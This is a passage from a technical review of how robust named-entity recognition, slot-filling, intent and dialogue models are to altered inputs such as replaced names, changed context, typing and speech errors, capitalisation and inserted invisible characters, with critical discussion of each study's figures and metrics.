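RoBERTa-CRF got 62.6% of the replaced names exactly right. It got only the type wrong for 14.3%, only the boundaries wrong for 9.3%, and both wrong for 3.1%, and it missed 10.8%. Lin and colleagues compare this with 86.4% exactly right, which they describe as the result on the original test set. That result is probably for the 494 names the method left unreplaced, because all its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 494. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the additional errors to wrong types and missed names, which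 account for about 57% of the difference in this comparison. Errors involving boundaries account for the other 43%.

### Memorised names or misleading names

Lin and colleagues conclude that NER models memorise names from their training data and make little use of context. In one altered sentence, "Next is A.A. Sidhu, a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", RoBERTa-CRF labelled the radio station as a person, although "a host of" suggests that it is not one.

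The way step 4 selected names makes this inference much weaker. It kept names that models had already got wrong without context, so the name itself gave either no evidence or misleading evidence. Such names will mislead any model that gives some weight to the name, even one that also uses context well. For example, one building was renamed "Jim Henson Company Lot", and the model marked "Jim Henson Company" as an organisation. A reader who did not know the place could easily do the same. The 29-point loss therefore measures performance on misleading names, and unfamiliar names in general may cause a smaller loss.

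The result even gives some evidence that the models use context. A model that ignored context should have failed on nearly all the names that passed the filter, yet RoBERTa-CRF still scored 63.4. However, a name alone is an odd input for a model trained on sentences, and some names may have failed the check only for that reason.

The losses also can't be compared directly because the two changes differ too much in size. Lin and colleagues replaced 6,939 of 7,433 names. To change the context, they replaced only 15,664 of about 153,000 tokens, or roughly one in ten, so most of the evidence around each name stayed in place.

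Random masking is meant to make the model rely less on names. It adds copies of the training sentences in which each letter of a name is replaced with a random one and the capitals stay in the same places. "Bob Dylan" might become "Kup Wvrod", still labelled as a person. The model can learn little from such a name except its length and capitals, so it has to use the rest of the sentence. Random masking raised RoBERTa-CRF's F1 on new names from 63.4 to 66.3 and left its score on the original test set almost unchanged, at 92.6. F1 also rose from 61.6 to 63.8 on a second set of sentences, the development set, so the gain is probably not due to a quirk of the test set.

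Random masking recovered only a tenth of the loss. This may mean that memorisation is not the whole problem, although a stronger version of the training could still recover more. Swapping names between training sentences helped less, raising the score to 64.7. Joining the first half of one sentence to the second half of another lowered the score to 61.1, perhaps because many of the joined sentences were ungrammatical.

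### Names chosen without a filter

Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, changed names and contexts in English, German and Hindi without first checking which changes made a model fail. They used four methods in all three languages:

- They shuffled the names of each type throughout the test set.
- They replaced people and places with entries from Faker, a program that generates names for a chosen country.
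- They hid up to three words outside the names in each sentence and had a language model fill the gaps.
- They combined shuffled names with changed context.

They also paraphrased about 500 sentences from each English collection with a commercial tool, and kept the 373 to 399 per collection in which they could still locate the names. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100 for four of their six collections, with one model per collection.

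| Test set | English news | English social media | German news | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 60 | 83 | 62 |
| Names shuffled | 87 | 63 | 80 | 55 |
| People and places from Faker | 84 | 64 | 81 | 61 |
| Context words changed | 84 | 58 | 78 | 52 |
| Names shuffled, context changed | 82 | 53 | 75 | 48 |
| Paraphrased | 80 | 65 | not tested | not tested |

On English news, substituting new people and places lowered scores by 7 points, as did changing a few context words. On German news and in Hindi, changing the context lowered scores more than either way of changing the names. These results differ greatly from Lin and colleagues'. The filter is a likely reason, but the data and models also differ, and the shuffled names may have been more common in the models' training data than obscure entries from Wikidata.

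The context changes sometimes produced ungrammatical text. One altered sentence began "We suspect the these killings", and some of the loss may come from such errors. Shuffling can also put a name where it makes little sense. In one sentence, Watford replaced Reuters as the organisation a spokesman had told something. Both are organisations in this data, but the sentence suits a news agency better than a football club, so it could mislead a model that uses context well.

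Scores on the social media data rose in three of the five altered sets. The original data comes from a competition on new and emerging names, many of which are hard to recognise, so the replacements may have been easier.

Srinivasan and Vajjala also rescored some models on entity boundaries alone, ignoring types. On English news with both changes, ordinary F1 fell by 9 points and the boundary score by only 3, so the model still found most names but gave more of them the wrong type. The score for organisations fell most, from 89 to 75. In Hindi, ordinary F1 fell by 14 points and the boundary score by 12, so the model was mostly failing to find the names or their boundaries.

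Some type errors are debatable. In "Indianapolis closes with games at Kansas City", the reference label for Indianapolis is location. When "begins" replaced "closes", the model's answer changed to organisation. The new answer is arguably better, because the sentence is about a sports team, but the change of verb should not have affected it.

They then trained on 60% of the sentences that had both changes and tested on the other 40%, averaging over ten runs. F1 on the altered English sentences rose from 82 to 87, whether they trained a new model or continued training the old one. Continued training raised F1 from 75 to 81 for German and from 48 to 55 for Hindi. New models reached 85 for German and 58 for Hindi.

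These gains may be overstated. Both parts came from the same test set, and shuffling spread its names across them, so the model could have learned some of the names it was later tested on. The retrained German model also improved from 83 to 89 on the original sentences. This gain is surprisingly large for training on altered text, and may partly come from near-copies of the test sentences in the training data.

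### Changing more of the context

Chen, Neves and Solorio left the names alone and changed up to five other words in each sentence. They attacked a fine-tuned BERT model on news, OntoNotes and social media text. They compared five ways of choosing the words:

- at random
- by part of speech
- by grammatical connection to the name
- by position in a noun phrase near the name
- by gradients that estimate how strongly each word affects the reading of the name

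They replaced each chosen word with either a WordNet synonym or a word that RoBERTa predicted for the gap. Changing five words lowered F1 by about 10% to 20%, while new context in Lin and colleagues' test caused a relative loss of 5% to 9%. NER models thus depend on context more than that test suggests, at least when more of the context changes.

Random choice and gradients were the two most effective methods. This casts some doubt on the idea behind the attack, that some words give a model much more information about a name than others. However, random choice lowered the similarity between the original and altered sentences, so some of its success may come from larger changes in meaning.

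RoBERTa's replacements hurt performance much more than synonyms did, but they are also more likely to change the correct answer. Chen, Neves and Solorio point out that replacing "rackets" with "guidance" turns "Wilson" from a company into a person. They restricted the replacements to avoid this, but a word that fits the gap can still change what the name refers to, and they did not report having people check the changed sentences. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be correct answers for the changed sentences.

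The attack was less effective on social media texts. Chen, Neves and Solorio suggest that the model never learned to rely much on context because these texts are so short and full of errors.

### Typing errors, speech errors and scanned pages

A spelling error inside a name changes the name but not the context around it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads text from scanned pages, makes such errors in regular patterns, such as reading "m" as "rn". *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Namysl and colleagues modelled these errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often one character replaces another. A developer can draw errors from the table and insert them into training sentences without changing the labels.

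Liu and colleagues applied this kind of training to slot filling, but with random character changes instead of scanner errors. They trained their model on 61,119 clean requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. They tested it on requests that paid workers had rewritten with five kinds of noise, and they labelled the slots in these requests by hand. One kind of noise, typing errors, included irregular abbreviations.

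The table compares a recurrent network, BiLSTM, with a version that uses BERT to encode the text. It gives F1, averaged over three runs, before and after adding copies of the training requests with random missing, extra or wrong characters to the training data.

| Test requests | BiLSTM | BiLSTM, with altered copies | BERT | BERT, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
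| Typing errors | 64.3 | 76.3 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| Speech recognition errors | 82.1 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrased | 88.1 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Wordier | 82.2 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Shortened | 85.9 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Typing errors were by far the most harmful, and BERT's pretraining helped only a little. Liu and colleagues explain that these errors mainly damage the slot values, while rewording mainly changes the surrounding text. A user who mistypes a hotel's name may give the model a string that was not in its training data.

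The training recovered more than a third of the loss from typing errors, but both models still scored almost 20 points below their scores on clean text. It slightly lowered BERT's scores on all three kinds of rewording. Eight other training methods did little better there, and the best raised BERT's average across the three kinds from 87.5 to 87.9.

Imitating a type of noise in training did not reliably help against it either. Training with randomly deleted words, to imitate shortened requests, raised BiLSTM's score on such requests to 87.5, while training with random character changes raised it to 88.1. Training with randomly added words slightly lowered the score on wordier requests. Random edits ignore meaning, which people take into account to some extent when they shorten or lengthen sentences.

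Liu and colleagues also tried a method similar to the logit pairing that Einolghozati and colleagues used for intents. It penalises differences between the model's outputs, or between its internal vectors, for a request and its altered copy, instead of training on the copy's labels. For BiLSTM with random character changes, the output version scored 73.7 on typing errors and the vector version 71.9, against 76.3 for training on the labelled copies. Logit pairing likewise added little for intents once the training data included altered copies.

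Liu and colleagues used a program to add several kinds of noise at once to requests from Snips. BiLSTM scored 33.0 with typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant additions together. Training on random character changes, combined with small adversarial shifts in the word vectors, raised this to 56.6. Across the four mixtures of noise, this training recovered an average of 44% of the lost F1, while the best combination on the human-written noise recovered 27%. Tests with program-made noise may therefore exaggerate the benefit of such training, since their errors follow rules similar to those used in training.

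### Small changes of seventeen kinds

Most of these tests used fine-tuned models. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) compares three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) with five LLMs. For its NER test, GPT-4o altered Wikipedia sentences in 17 ways, from spelling errors to dialect, with about 100 sentences for each. The researchers discarded sentences that had changed too much. Paid annotators rejected versions that were not fluent or lacked the intended change, and relabelled the rest where the correct answer might have changed.

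The measure, "unrobustness", is

U = (100/N) × Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where oᵢ and mᵢ are the model's scores on the original and altered versions of sentence i, and N is the number of sentences. For NER, the score of a sentence is its F1. If 10 sentences in 100 go from entirely right to entirely wrong and another 10 do the opposite, U is 20 although the average F1 has not changed. Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements deliberately, because they show that the answer depends on the wording. But a model that fails on every sentence before and after the change has a perfect U of 0, so U cannot show which model recognises names best.

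The table gives U for some of the changes. The last column averages all eight models, including the three not shown.

| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and terms from other regions | 25.1 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| Capitalisation | 0.9 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| Two entities swapped | 8.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
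| Punctuation | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| Spelling | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| Linking words | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 8.4 |

Names from regions that are probably rare in training data, such as Oceania and Central Asia, had the largest effect, but in most cases the new names were easier for the models to recognise. This is further evidence that the collapse in Lin and colleagues' test depended on choosing misleading names. The reference answers are less certain here than for most changes, because a majority of annotators agreed on the label for only 59% of the altered sentences.

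Capital letters are a strong clue to names in English, so changing them understandably affected most models. BERT's score of 0.9 is odd because Otmakhova and colleagues list a version that distinguishes capitals. In two other tasks, changing capitals didn't alter BERT's results for a single sentence, which looks more like the version that converts all text to lower case. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 also each have identical results for changes of length and of style, including the margins of error, so one set may be a copying mistake, though it would have only a small effect on the averages.

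GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer, had the two highest averages. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust on this task, but they ran these two at a temperature of 1 and the other LLMs at 0. A model at 0 nearly always picks the most probable next token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same sentence.

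Random variation alone could produce scores of this size. If a model gets a sentence entirely right with probability p and entirely wrong otherwise, two independent runs on the unaltered sentence differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.95 that is 9.5%, slightly more than GPT-5's average U. Otmakhova and colleagues did not report repeated runs on unaltered sentences, which would have shown how much of U is due to chance. Their margins of error account for the choice of sentences but not for randomness in the model's answers.

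The scores are consistent with a large random component. The lowest U for any change was 6.3 for GPT-5 and 8.2 for DeepSeek R1, while each of the other six models had at least one score of 2.2 or less. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again with a line in the prompt naming the change, the effect on its scores ranged from a fall of 5.2 to a rise of 1.0. Both the hint and chance may have contributed to these differences.

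Temperature is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also ran at a temperature of 1 on school mathematics and had the lowest average U of the five LLMs there. A mathematics problem has one number as its answer, while an NER prompt leaves more choices open, such as whether a title is part of a name, so small random differences can change the score. All eight models are now more than a year old, so their ranking may not hold for current ones.

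## The same noise applied to intents and entities

Typing errors lowered the F1 of Liu and colleagues' slot-filling models by about 30 points, but lowered the accuracy of Ganesh and colleagues' most accurate intent model by only about 10 points. The two tests used different models, requests and errors, so the difference doesn't show that slot filling is more sensitive to typing errors than intent recognition. Showing that would require testing the same model on both tasks with the same altered messages.

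Sengupta and colleagues at Amazon ran such a test in 2021. Their model was BERT with two small output layers. One predicts the intent from a vector that summarises the whole message, and the other predicts a slot label for each token from that token's vector. They trained the model on ATIS and on Snips and averaged the scores over three training runs.

### Seven ways to alter a message

Trained annotators made five of the seven kinds of change by hand, on roughly 200 messages from each collection. They were told to change only the words around the slot values. "Book a flight from San Jose to NYC" could become "reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC" or "book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC". If an annotator found no workable change, the message was dropped, which left only 99 ATIS messages with abbreviations and 115 with changed word forms. Specialists then checked a quarter of each set for realism.

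Programs generated the other two kinds of noise from all 893 ATIS and 700 Snips test messages. One program capitalized every letter, and the other replaced 15% of the words with misspellings from public lists of real errors. Both could change slot values, although most of the misspellings affected other words.

| Test messages | ATIS, intent accuracy | ATIS, slot F1 | Snips, intent accuracy | Snips, slot F1 |
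|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
| All capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Changed word forms | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Added punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |

The first row averages over the original versions of all the sets, so it is only an approximate baseline for each set. This probably explains why intent accuracy on ATIS seems to rise with added punctuation.

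### Changed wording and changed spelling

On ATIS, changed wording mainly hurt intent recognition. Compared with the original versions of the same messages, synonyms lowered intent accuracy by 19.8 points and slot F1 by 2.8, and paraphrases lowered them by 18.6 and 3.0. Misspellings mainly hurt slot filling. Sengupta and colleagues report that misspellings lowered intent accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, though in another of their comparisons, on the full ATIS test set, it fell from 98.8% to 97.3%, and slot F1 fell from 95.6 to 86.5.

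Only the spelling part of this pattern also appears on Snips, where paraphrases lowered intent accuracy by 0.2 points and synonyms had a negligible effect. Sengupta and colleagues explain that the ATIS training messages tie single words to intents, such as "flight" to a flight search and "plane" to a question about aircraft. Replacing "flights" with "planes" therefore changed the model's answer. Outside the slot values, ATIS has only 430 different words, compared with 842 in Snips, so the model had less variety to learn from. Some of these errors may also be debatable, since "planes" can mean aircraft types, and Sengupta and colleagues describe a check of realism but no separate check of the intent labels.

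The design also protected the slots, because replacing "flight" with a synonym removes the main evidence for the intent but leaves "San Jose" intact. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names instead, their best entity model lost 29 points, though they had picked replacements that misled such models.

But slot labelling can get worse even when the slot values stay the same. Abbreviations lowered slot scores by 16.5 points on ATIS and 8.9 on Snips, compared with 12.3 and 0.7 for intents. ATIS has separate labels for a flight's origin and destination, so writing "2" for "to" may remove the clue that distinguishes them. Sengupta and colleagues point instead to unfamiliar vocabulary. Many ATIS abbreviations are specific to travel, such as "tix" for "tickets", while those in Snips are more general, such as "@" for "at", and probably appeared more often in BERT's training data.

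*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020) gives some support to the idea that damage to slot values matters more than the number of words changed. It reports one F1 score for intents and slots combined, on requests about travel and restaurants. Paraphrasing changed 74% of the words but only 13% of the slot values, and lowered BERT's score from 93.4 to 88.5. Simulated speech recognition errors changed 15% of the words but 41% of the slot values, and lowered the score to 82.4. Replacing slot values with other valid ones did much less harm. On 240 requests that people spoke aloud, the score was 65.2, so testing one kind of simulated noise at a time may greatly underestimate losses in real use.

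### Capitals, scoring and small samples

The collapse under capitals comes more from the version of BERT than from the two tasks. That version is case-sensitive, and its tokenizer splits an unfamiliar "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD". The ATIS training messages were mostly in lower case, and the Snips messages used ordinary capitals, so the model had little chance to learn what such fragments mean. For ATIS, a developer could avoid nearly all of the loss by converting messages to lower case before passing them to the model.

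When messages were in capitals, intent accuracy was still far higher on ATIS than on Snips. This is probably because most ATIS messages ask for flights, so a model that defaults to that intent is usually right. Defaulting to a single answer does not raise slot F1 to a comparable degree.

The tests with capitals also account for most of the average loss. Sengupta and colleagues report average losses of 13.5 points for intents and 18.9 for slots. Averaging the losses in the table gives slightly lower figures, 11.9 and 17.0. Without the two tests with capitals, the averages are 4.9 and 5.2, so the two tasks lose almost the same amount overall, though different changes hurt them.

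The scoring rule makes the slot losses from spelling look larger, because it counts a half-marked name twice, but it can't account for all of them. Suppose every slot error were a half-marked name and the model got a share c of the slots right. Ordinary F1 would then equal c, while counting each error once would give

2c / (1 + c)

For misspellings on ATIS, this would reduce the slot loss from 9.1 points to 5.0, still well above the intent loss of 1.5. F1 under capitals would rise only from 22.7 to 37.0. The rule probably matters most for punctuation, because a common error was to include the full stop after "Pittsburgh" in the city name.

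Chance matters more for the hand-made sets. With 99 messages, the 85.5% intent accuracy under abbreviations has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 0.7-point loss on Snips amounts to less than one message. The synonym loss on ATIS, about 45 of 225 messages, is too large to be chance. But many of those messages may depend on the same few words, such as "flight", so the loss is weaker evidence about synonyms in general than 45 independent errors would be.

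### Training on one kind of noise to resist another

Sengupta and colleagues then added altered copies of messages to the training data, one kind of noise at a time. They generated these copies automatically, for example by translating messages into Chinese and back, whereas people produced most of the test sets. So, except for capitalization, the gains can't come simply from training and testing with the same rules.

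Training on one kind of noise often helped with another, an effect called cross-noise robustness transfer. On ATIS, adding synonyms to the training data raised intent accuracy on paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%. Adding paraphrases raised accuracy on synonyms from 76.8% to 91.8%, slightly more than adding synonyms did. Both additions weaken the link between a single word and an intent. Adding misspellings raised slot F1 on abbreviations from 78.0 to 87.8, probably because both produce unfamiliar word fragments. Adding paraphrases raised slot F1 on punctuated messages from 87.8 to 93.1, since the translation software used to create paraphrases often inserts punctuation.

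They describe capitals as unrelated to the other kinds of noise. That fits the Snips results, but on ATIS, adding misspellings raised slot F1 under capitals from 22.7 to 50.1.

Training on misspellings helped much more when they appeared in the task's labelled data. When Sengupta and colleagues added misspellings to the general text used to pretrain BERT, slot F1 on misspelled ATIS messages rose only from 86.5 to 86.8. It rose to 94.6 when the labelled training messages contained misspellings.

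The best single model was trained on all the kinds of noise together, in proportions chosen on separate validation data. On the altered messages, it gained an average of 10.8 points for intents and 15 for slots. Most of this came from better handling of capitals, and without that test the average gain was about 3 points for each task. Intent accuracy on ATIS was still only 91.4% for paraphrases and 91.7% for synonyms, while slot F1 on misspellings had recovered to 95.0. Slot F1 on paraphrases did not improve. Training on the mixture also took longer, increasing the time on ATIS from 13 minutes to 57.

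### Errors that Wikipedia editors corrected

Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, also allowed errors in slot values. They collected errors that Wikipedia editors had corrected and inserted them into test sentences, changing up to four words in each and using common errors more often. They tested two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mBERT, both fine-tuned only on English examples. The scores are fairly low even before noise is added because they are averages over several languages.

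| Task | XLM-R, unaltered | XLM-R, with errors | XLM-R, loss | mBERT, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, ATIS | 90.7 | 89.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Slots, ATIS | 71.5 | 62.3 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Intents, Snips | 92.9 | 90.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Slots, Snips | 68.0 | 61.6 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Names, Wikipedia | 74.1 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Textual entailment | 76.7 | 74.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Cooper Stickland and colleagues suggest that a model can ignore one damaged word when it labels a whole sentence, but a slot or entity model must label every token, including the damaged ones. The errors also led XLM-R to mark more ordinary words as slots. On German ATIS messages, these false slots rose from 208 to 315.

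Slots lost more points than intents in all four comparisons, but they also started with many more errors. In relative terms, XLM-R's slot errors on ATIS increased by about 32% and its intent errors by 11%. On Snips, its intent errors increased more than its slot errors, by 35% compared with 20%.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built a similar collection of Wikipedia errors and tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on all the test languages, so most intent scores on clean text were near 99%. The table gives average losses in points for five of the models.

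| Model | Intents | Textual entailment | Names, F1 before and after | Names, loss | Names, loss as share of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.7 | 6.5 | 90.2, 86.3 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R | 0.5 | 6.1 | 88.2, 84.8 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5, 13 billion | 0.3 | 4.4 | 45.2, 43.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.6 | 5.7 | 50.7, 46.0 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 0.6 | 5.4 | 58.1, 49.8 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

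All nine models lost less than one point on intents and about 2 to 8 points on names. This fits the earlier results but adds little, because the two tasks had different noise. Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelled names, and many sentences in the entity data are little more than a name. For the entity task, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues therefore used a program that imitates keyboard typos. These typos often fall in the name itself, and the sentence has few other words to identify it. The intent data consisted of whole requests with only seven possible intents.

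The textual entailment results also show that labelling a whole sentence does not in itself protect a model. These texts were about three times as long as the requests and contained about three times as many errors, and a damaged word can be the one that determines whether one sentence follows from another. The intents in Snips are easier to recognise because several words usually indicate the same intent.

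Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that mT5 is the most robust family. For names, this depends on measuring the drop in F1 points rather than as a share of the original score. The largest mT5 lost the same share of its F1 as mBERT, and it found far fewer names even in clean text. Training on altered text reduced BLOOM's drop on English names from 6.1 points to 3.4, but mostly because its score on clean text fell. Its score on altered text rose by only half a point.

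### Whether newer LLMs show the same pattern

Evidence from newer LLMs only partly supports the pattern. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored intents and entities separately on the same spoken requests to a home assistant. In one of their systems, Whisper transcribed the speech and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced the intent and entities. The researchers added babble, a mixture of other people's voices, at several signal-to-noise ratios. The last column gives SLU-F1, a more lenient entity score that allows partial credit for near misses.

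| Input | Intent accuracy | Entity F1 | SLU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 91.2 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Speech without added noise | 82.0 | 59.8 | 70.2 |
| 10 dB | 68.0 | 51.1 | 62.4 |
| 5 dB | 50.7 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| 0 dB | 26.1 | 20.7 | 30.0 |

Switching from correct text to transcripts of clean speech lowered the intent score by 9.2 points and the entity score by 24.0. The entity score still fell by 15.8 points under lenient scoring, so strict scoring explains only part of the difference. Adding babble at 0 dB then lowered the intent score by more points than the entity score, and both fell by about two thirds. Entity recognition was therefore more sensitive to the first few errors, but heavy noise removed much of the information both tasks needed.

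A second system, which worked directly from the audio without a transcript, did better on intents at every noise level, but its gains on entities were smaller and less consistent. In one case, a smaller version correctly recognised a request to play music but returned "rock" instead of "rap". Choi and colleagues used only one family of models and one training run for each model.

For typed messages, the evidence on LLMs is less direct. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on slots alone. F1 fell from 71.4 on clean requests to 40.7 with typing errors and 55.6 with paraphrases, so spelling again did more damage than wording. But the clean set contained only 30 requests, and the model is now three years old. Typing errors also affect intent recognition in prompted models. On ATIS, the score of the most accurate model tested by Ganesh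 and colleagues fell far more than that of the fine-tuned BERT.

Tool-using LLMs face a similar pair of tasks because they must choose a tool and fill in its arguments. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It scored each tool call as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether the tool choice or the arguments were wrong. The paper also cites Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, who reworded requests and changed the set of available tools. Accuracy fell by 13% to 19% in their tests, and many of the errors were wrong argument values.

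## Chatbots under noisy and altered messages

A tester can compare a tool call with the correct one, but a prose reply has no single correct wording, and an LLM may word its reply differently each time it receives the same message. If a typing error in the message changes the reply, the tester still has to find out whether the change matters.

### New wording, a new answer or a new action

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book the last train to Cambridge but mistypes "last". The assistant might book the right train and confirm it in different words, which does no harm. It might also book the right train but state the wrong departure time, or book an earlier train. A program that compares the reply word by word with the reply to the correctly typed message could flag all three cases equally. To tell them apart, the tester has to check both the departure time in the reply and the booking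 itself.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness with a sum that, slightly simplified, is

L(X, Y) + α × L(X′, Y′) + β × d(X, X′)

X and X′ are the original and altered messages, and Y and Y′ are the correct answers to them. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, d measures the difference between its two answers, and α and β are weights. A robust model keeps the sum low even for the worst alteration. The last term penalizes inconsistency, so it is lowest when the model gives the same answer twice, even if that answer is wrong. It can also be misleading when the alteration changes the correct answer. If "Book the train" becomes "Don't book the train", an assistant that books the train both times minimizes the last term, but its second answer is wrong.

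Repeating each test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, two separate replies differ in 32% of cases, and the majority answers from two sets of three runs still differ in 18.6%.

### One missed word in a chain of models

Conversations are harder to score than single messages because an early mistake can affect every later reply. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RADDLE*, built an early test of whole dialogue systems under noise. They describe the traditional system as a chain of four models:

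1. A language understanding model extracts the intent and slots from the message.
2. A state tracker combines these with earlier turns into a list of what the user wants, which the system often uses to search a database.
3. A policy model chooses the next action, such as offering a result or asking a question.
4. A language generation model puts that action into words.

In one conversation, a user wants to visit a college in the centre of town. If the understanding model misses the word "center", the tracker records no area and the database returns colleges from the whole city. The policy model may then offer one on the outskirts, which the generation model describes in a fluent sentence. The tracker, policy model and generation model have each handled their input correctly, and the reply may contain no sign of the error. When the user asks for "the postcode and address for that college",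 the system gives those of the wrong college.

Peng and colleagues score the tracker by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which it has every one of the user's requirements right. The list carries over from turn to turn, so if the tracker misses a slot in the first of six turns and never recovers it, all six turns count as wrong. The same mistake in the last turn costs only one. For complete systems they use

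Combined = (Inform + Success) × 0.5 + BLEU

Inform measures how often the system offers a suitable item, Success measures how often it also supplies all the information the user asked for, and BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reply written by a person. A system with 80% Inform, 70% Success and a BLEU of 15 has a combined score of 90. If its replies were equally correct but less typically worded, and BLEU fell to 5, the combined score would be 80. It would also be 80 if Inform and Success each fell by 10 points, so the combined score alone doesn't show whether the wording or the answers changed.

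For the noise tests, paid workers paraphrased, lengthened and shortened the users' messages and added abbreviations such as "Plz tell me addr". Speech errors turned "what's available" into "once available" and "postcode" into "postcard". The best system was SOLOIST, a single language model that replaces the whole chain, but even it scored fairly low in the robustness tests. Each system had only 50 training examples per subject, such as hotels or trains, which may explain some of this weakness. It can't explain all of it, since Liu and colleagues took their noisy requests from RADDLE and found large losses from typing errors despite using far more training data.

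These tests use fixed conversations, so the user never reacts to a wrong reply. A real user might give up, or might correct the system straight away, which would make the error less serious than it looks.

### Recovering a word from its letters

An LLM chatbot has no separate model for understanding messages, but a misspelling still changes the tokens it receives. "Alram" might become "al" and "ram", whose vectors the model learned from different words. The model can recover the meaning only in its later layers, where it combines information from neighbouring tokens.

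In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case. They gave models problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, with the text unchanged but every character as a separate token. The table gives accuracy for six of their nine models.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
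| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The larger models' performance dropped only slightly, although text in this form is rare in their training data. Unfamiliar tokens alone are therefore unlikely to make a large model's performance collapse.

Zhuo and colleagues also inserted invisible characters, chosen at random from a set of 256, after every visible one. They wanted a way to stop people from pasting exam questions into chatbots. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise. The table gives accuracy on the same problems.

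| Model | No insertions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B lost 5 points when each character was its own token, but more than 80 points when one invisible character followed each letter. Ignoring noise therefore seems to be a separate ability from reading letter by letter, and models differ far more in how well they ignore noise.

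Irregular noise lowers accuracy more than regular noise. With reasoning off, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with exactly one insertion per character, but 25.8% when the number varied randomly between zero and two. Noise also lowers accuracy more in longer messages. Adding a long passage of irrelevant background to each problem lowered the model's accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.2% when the text was clean, but from 43.4% to 5.2% with one insertion per character.

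The tokenizer can still increase the damage. When the inserted character was a visible "A", accuracy fell to 3.2%, and two insertions did less damage than one. Zhuo and colleagues found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letters beside it, so the model no longer received the original letters separately. When they made each character its own token, this anomaly disappeared.

They then examined how Qwen3-30B handled one insertion per character, with reasoning off. In 67.3% of its replies, it wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Its answers were right 93% of the time when that version was accurate, 28% when it contained mistakes or left something out, and 33% when there was no clean version. Some of this difference may arise because problems that are easy to restore are also easy to solve.

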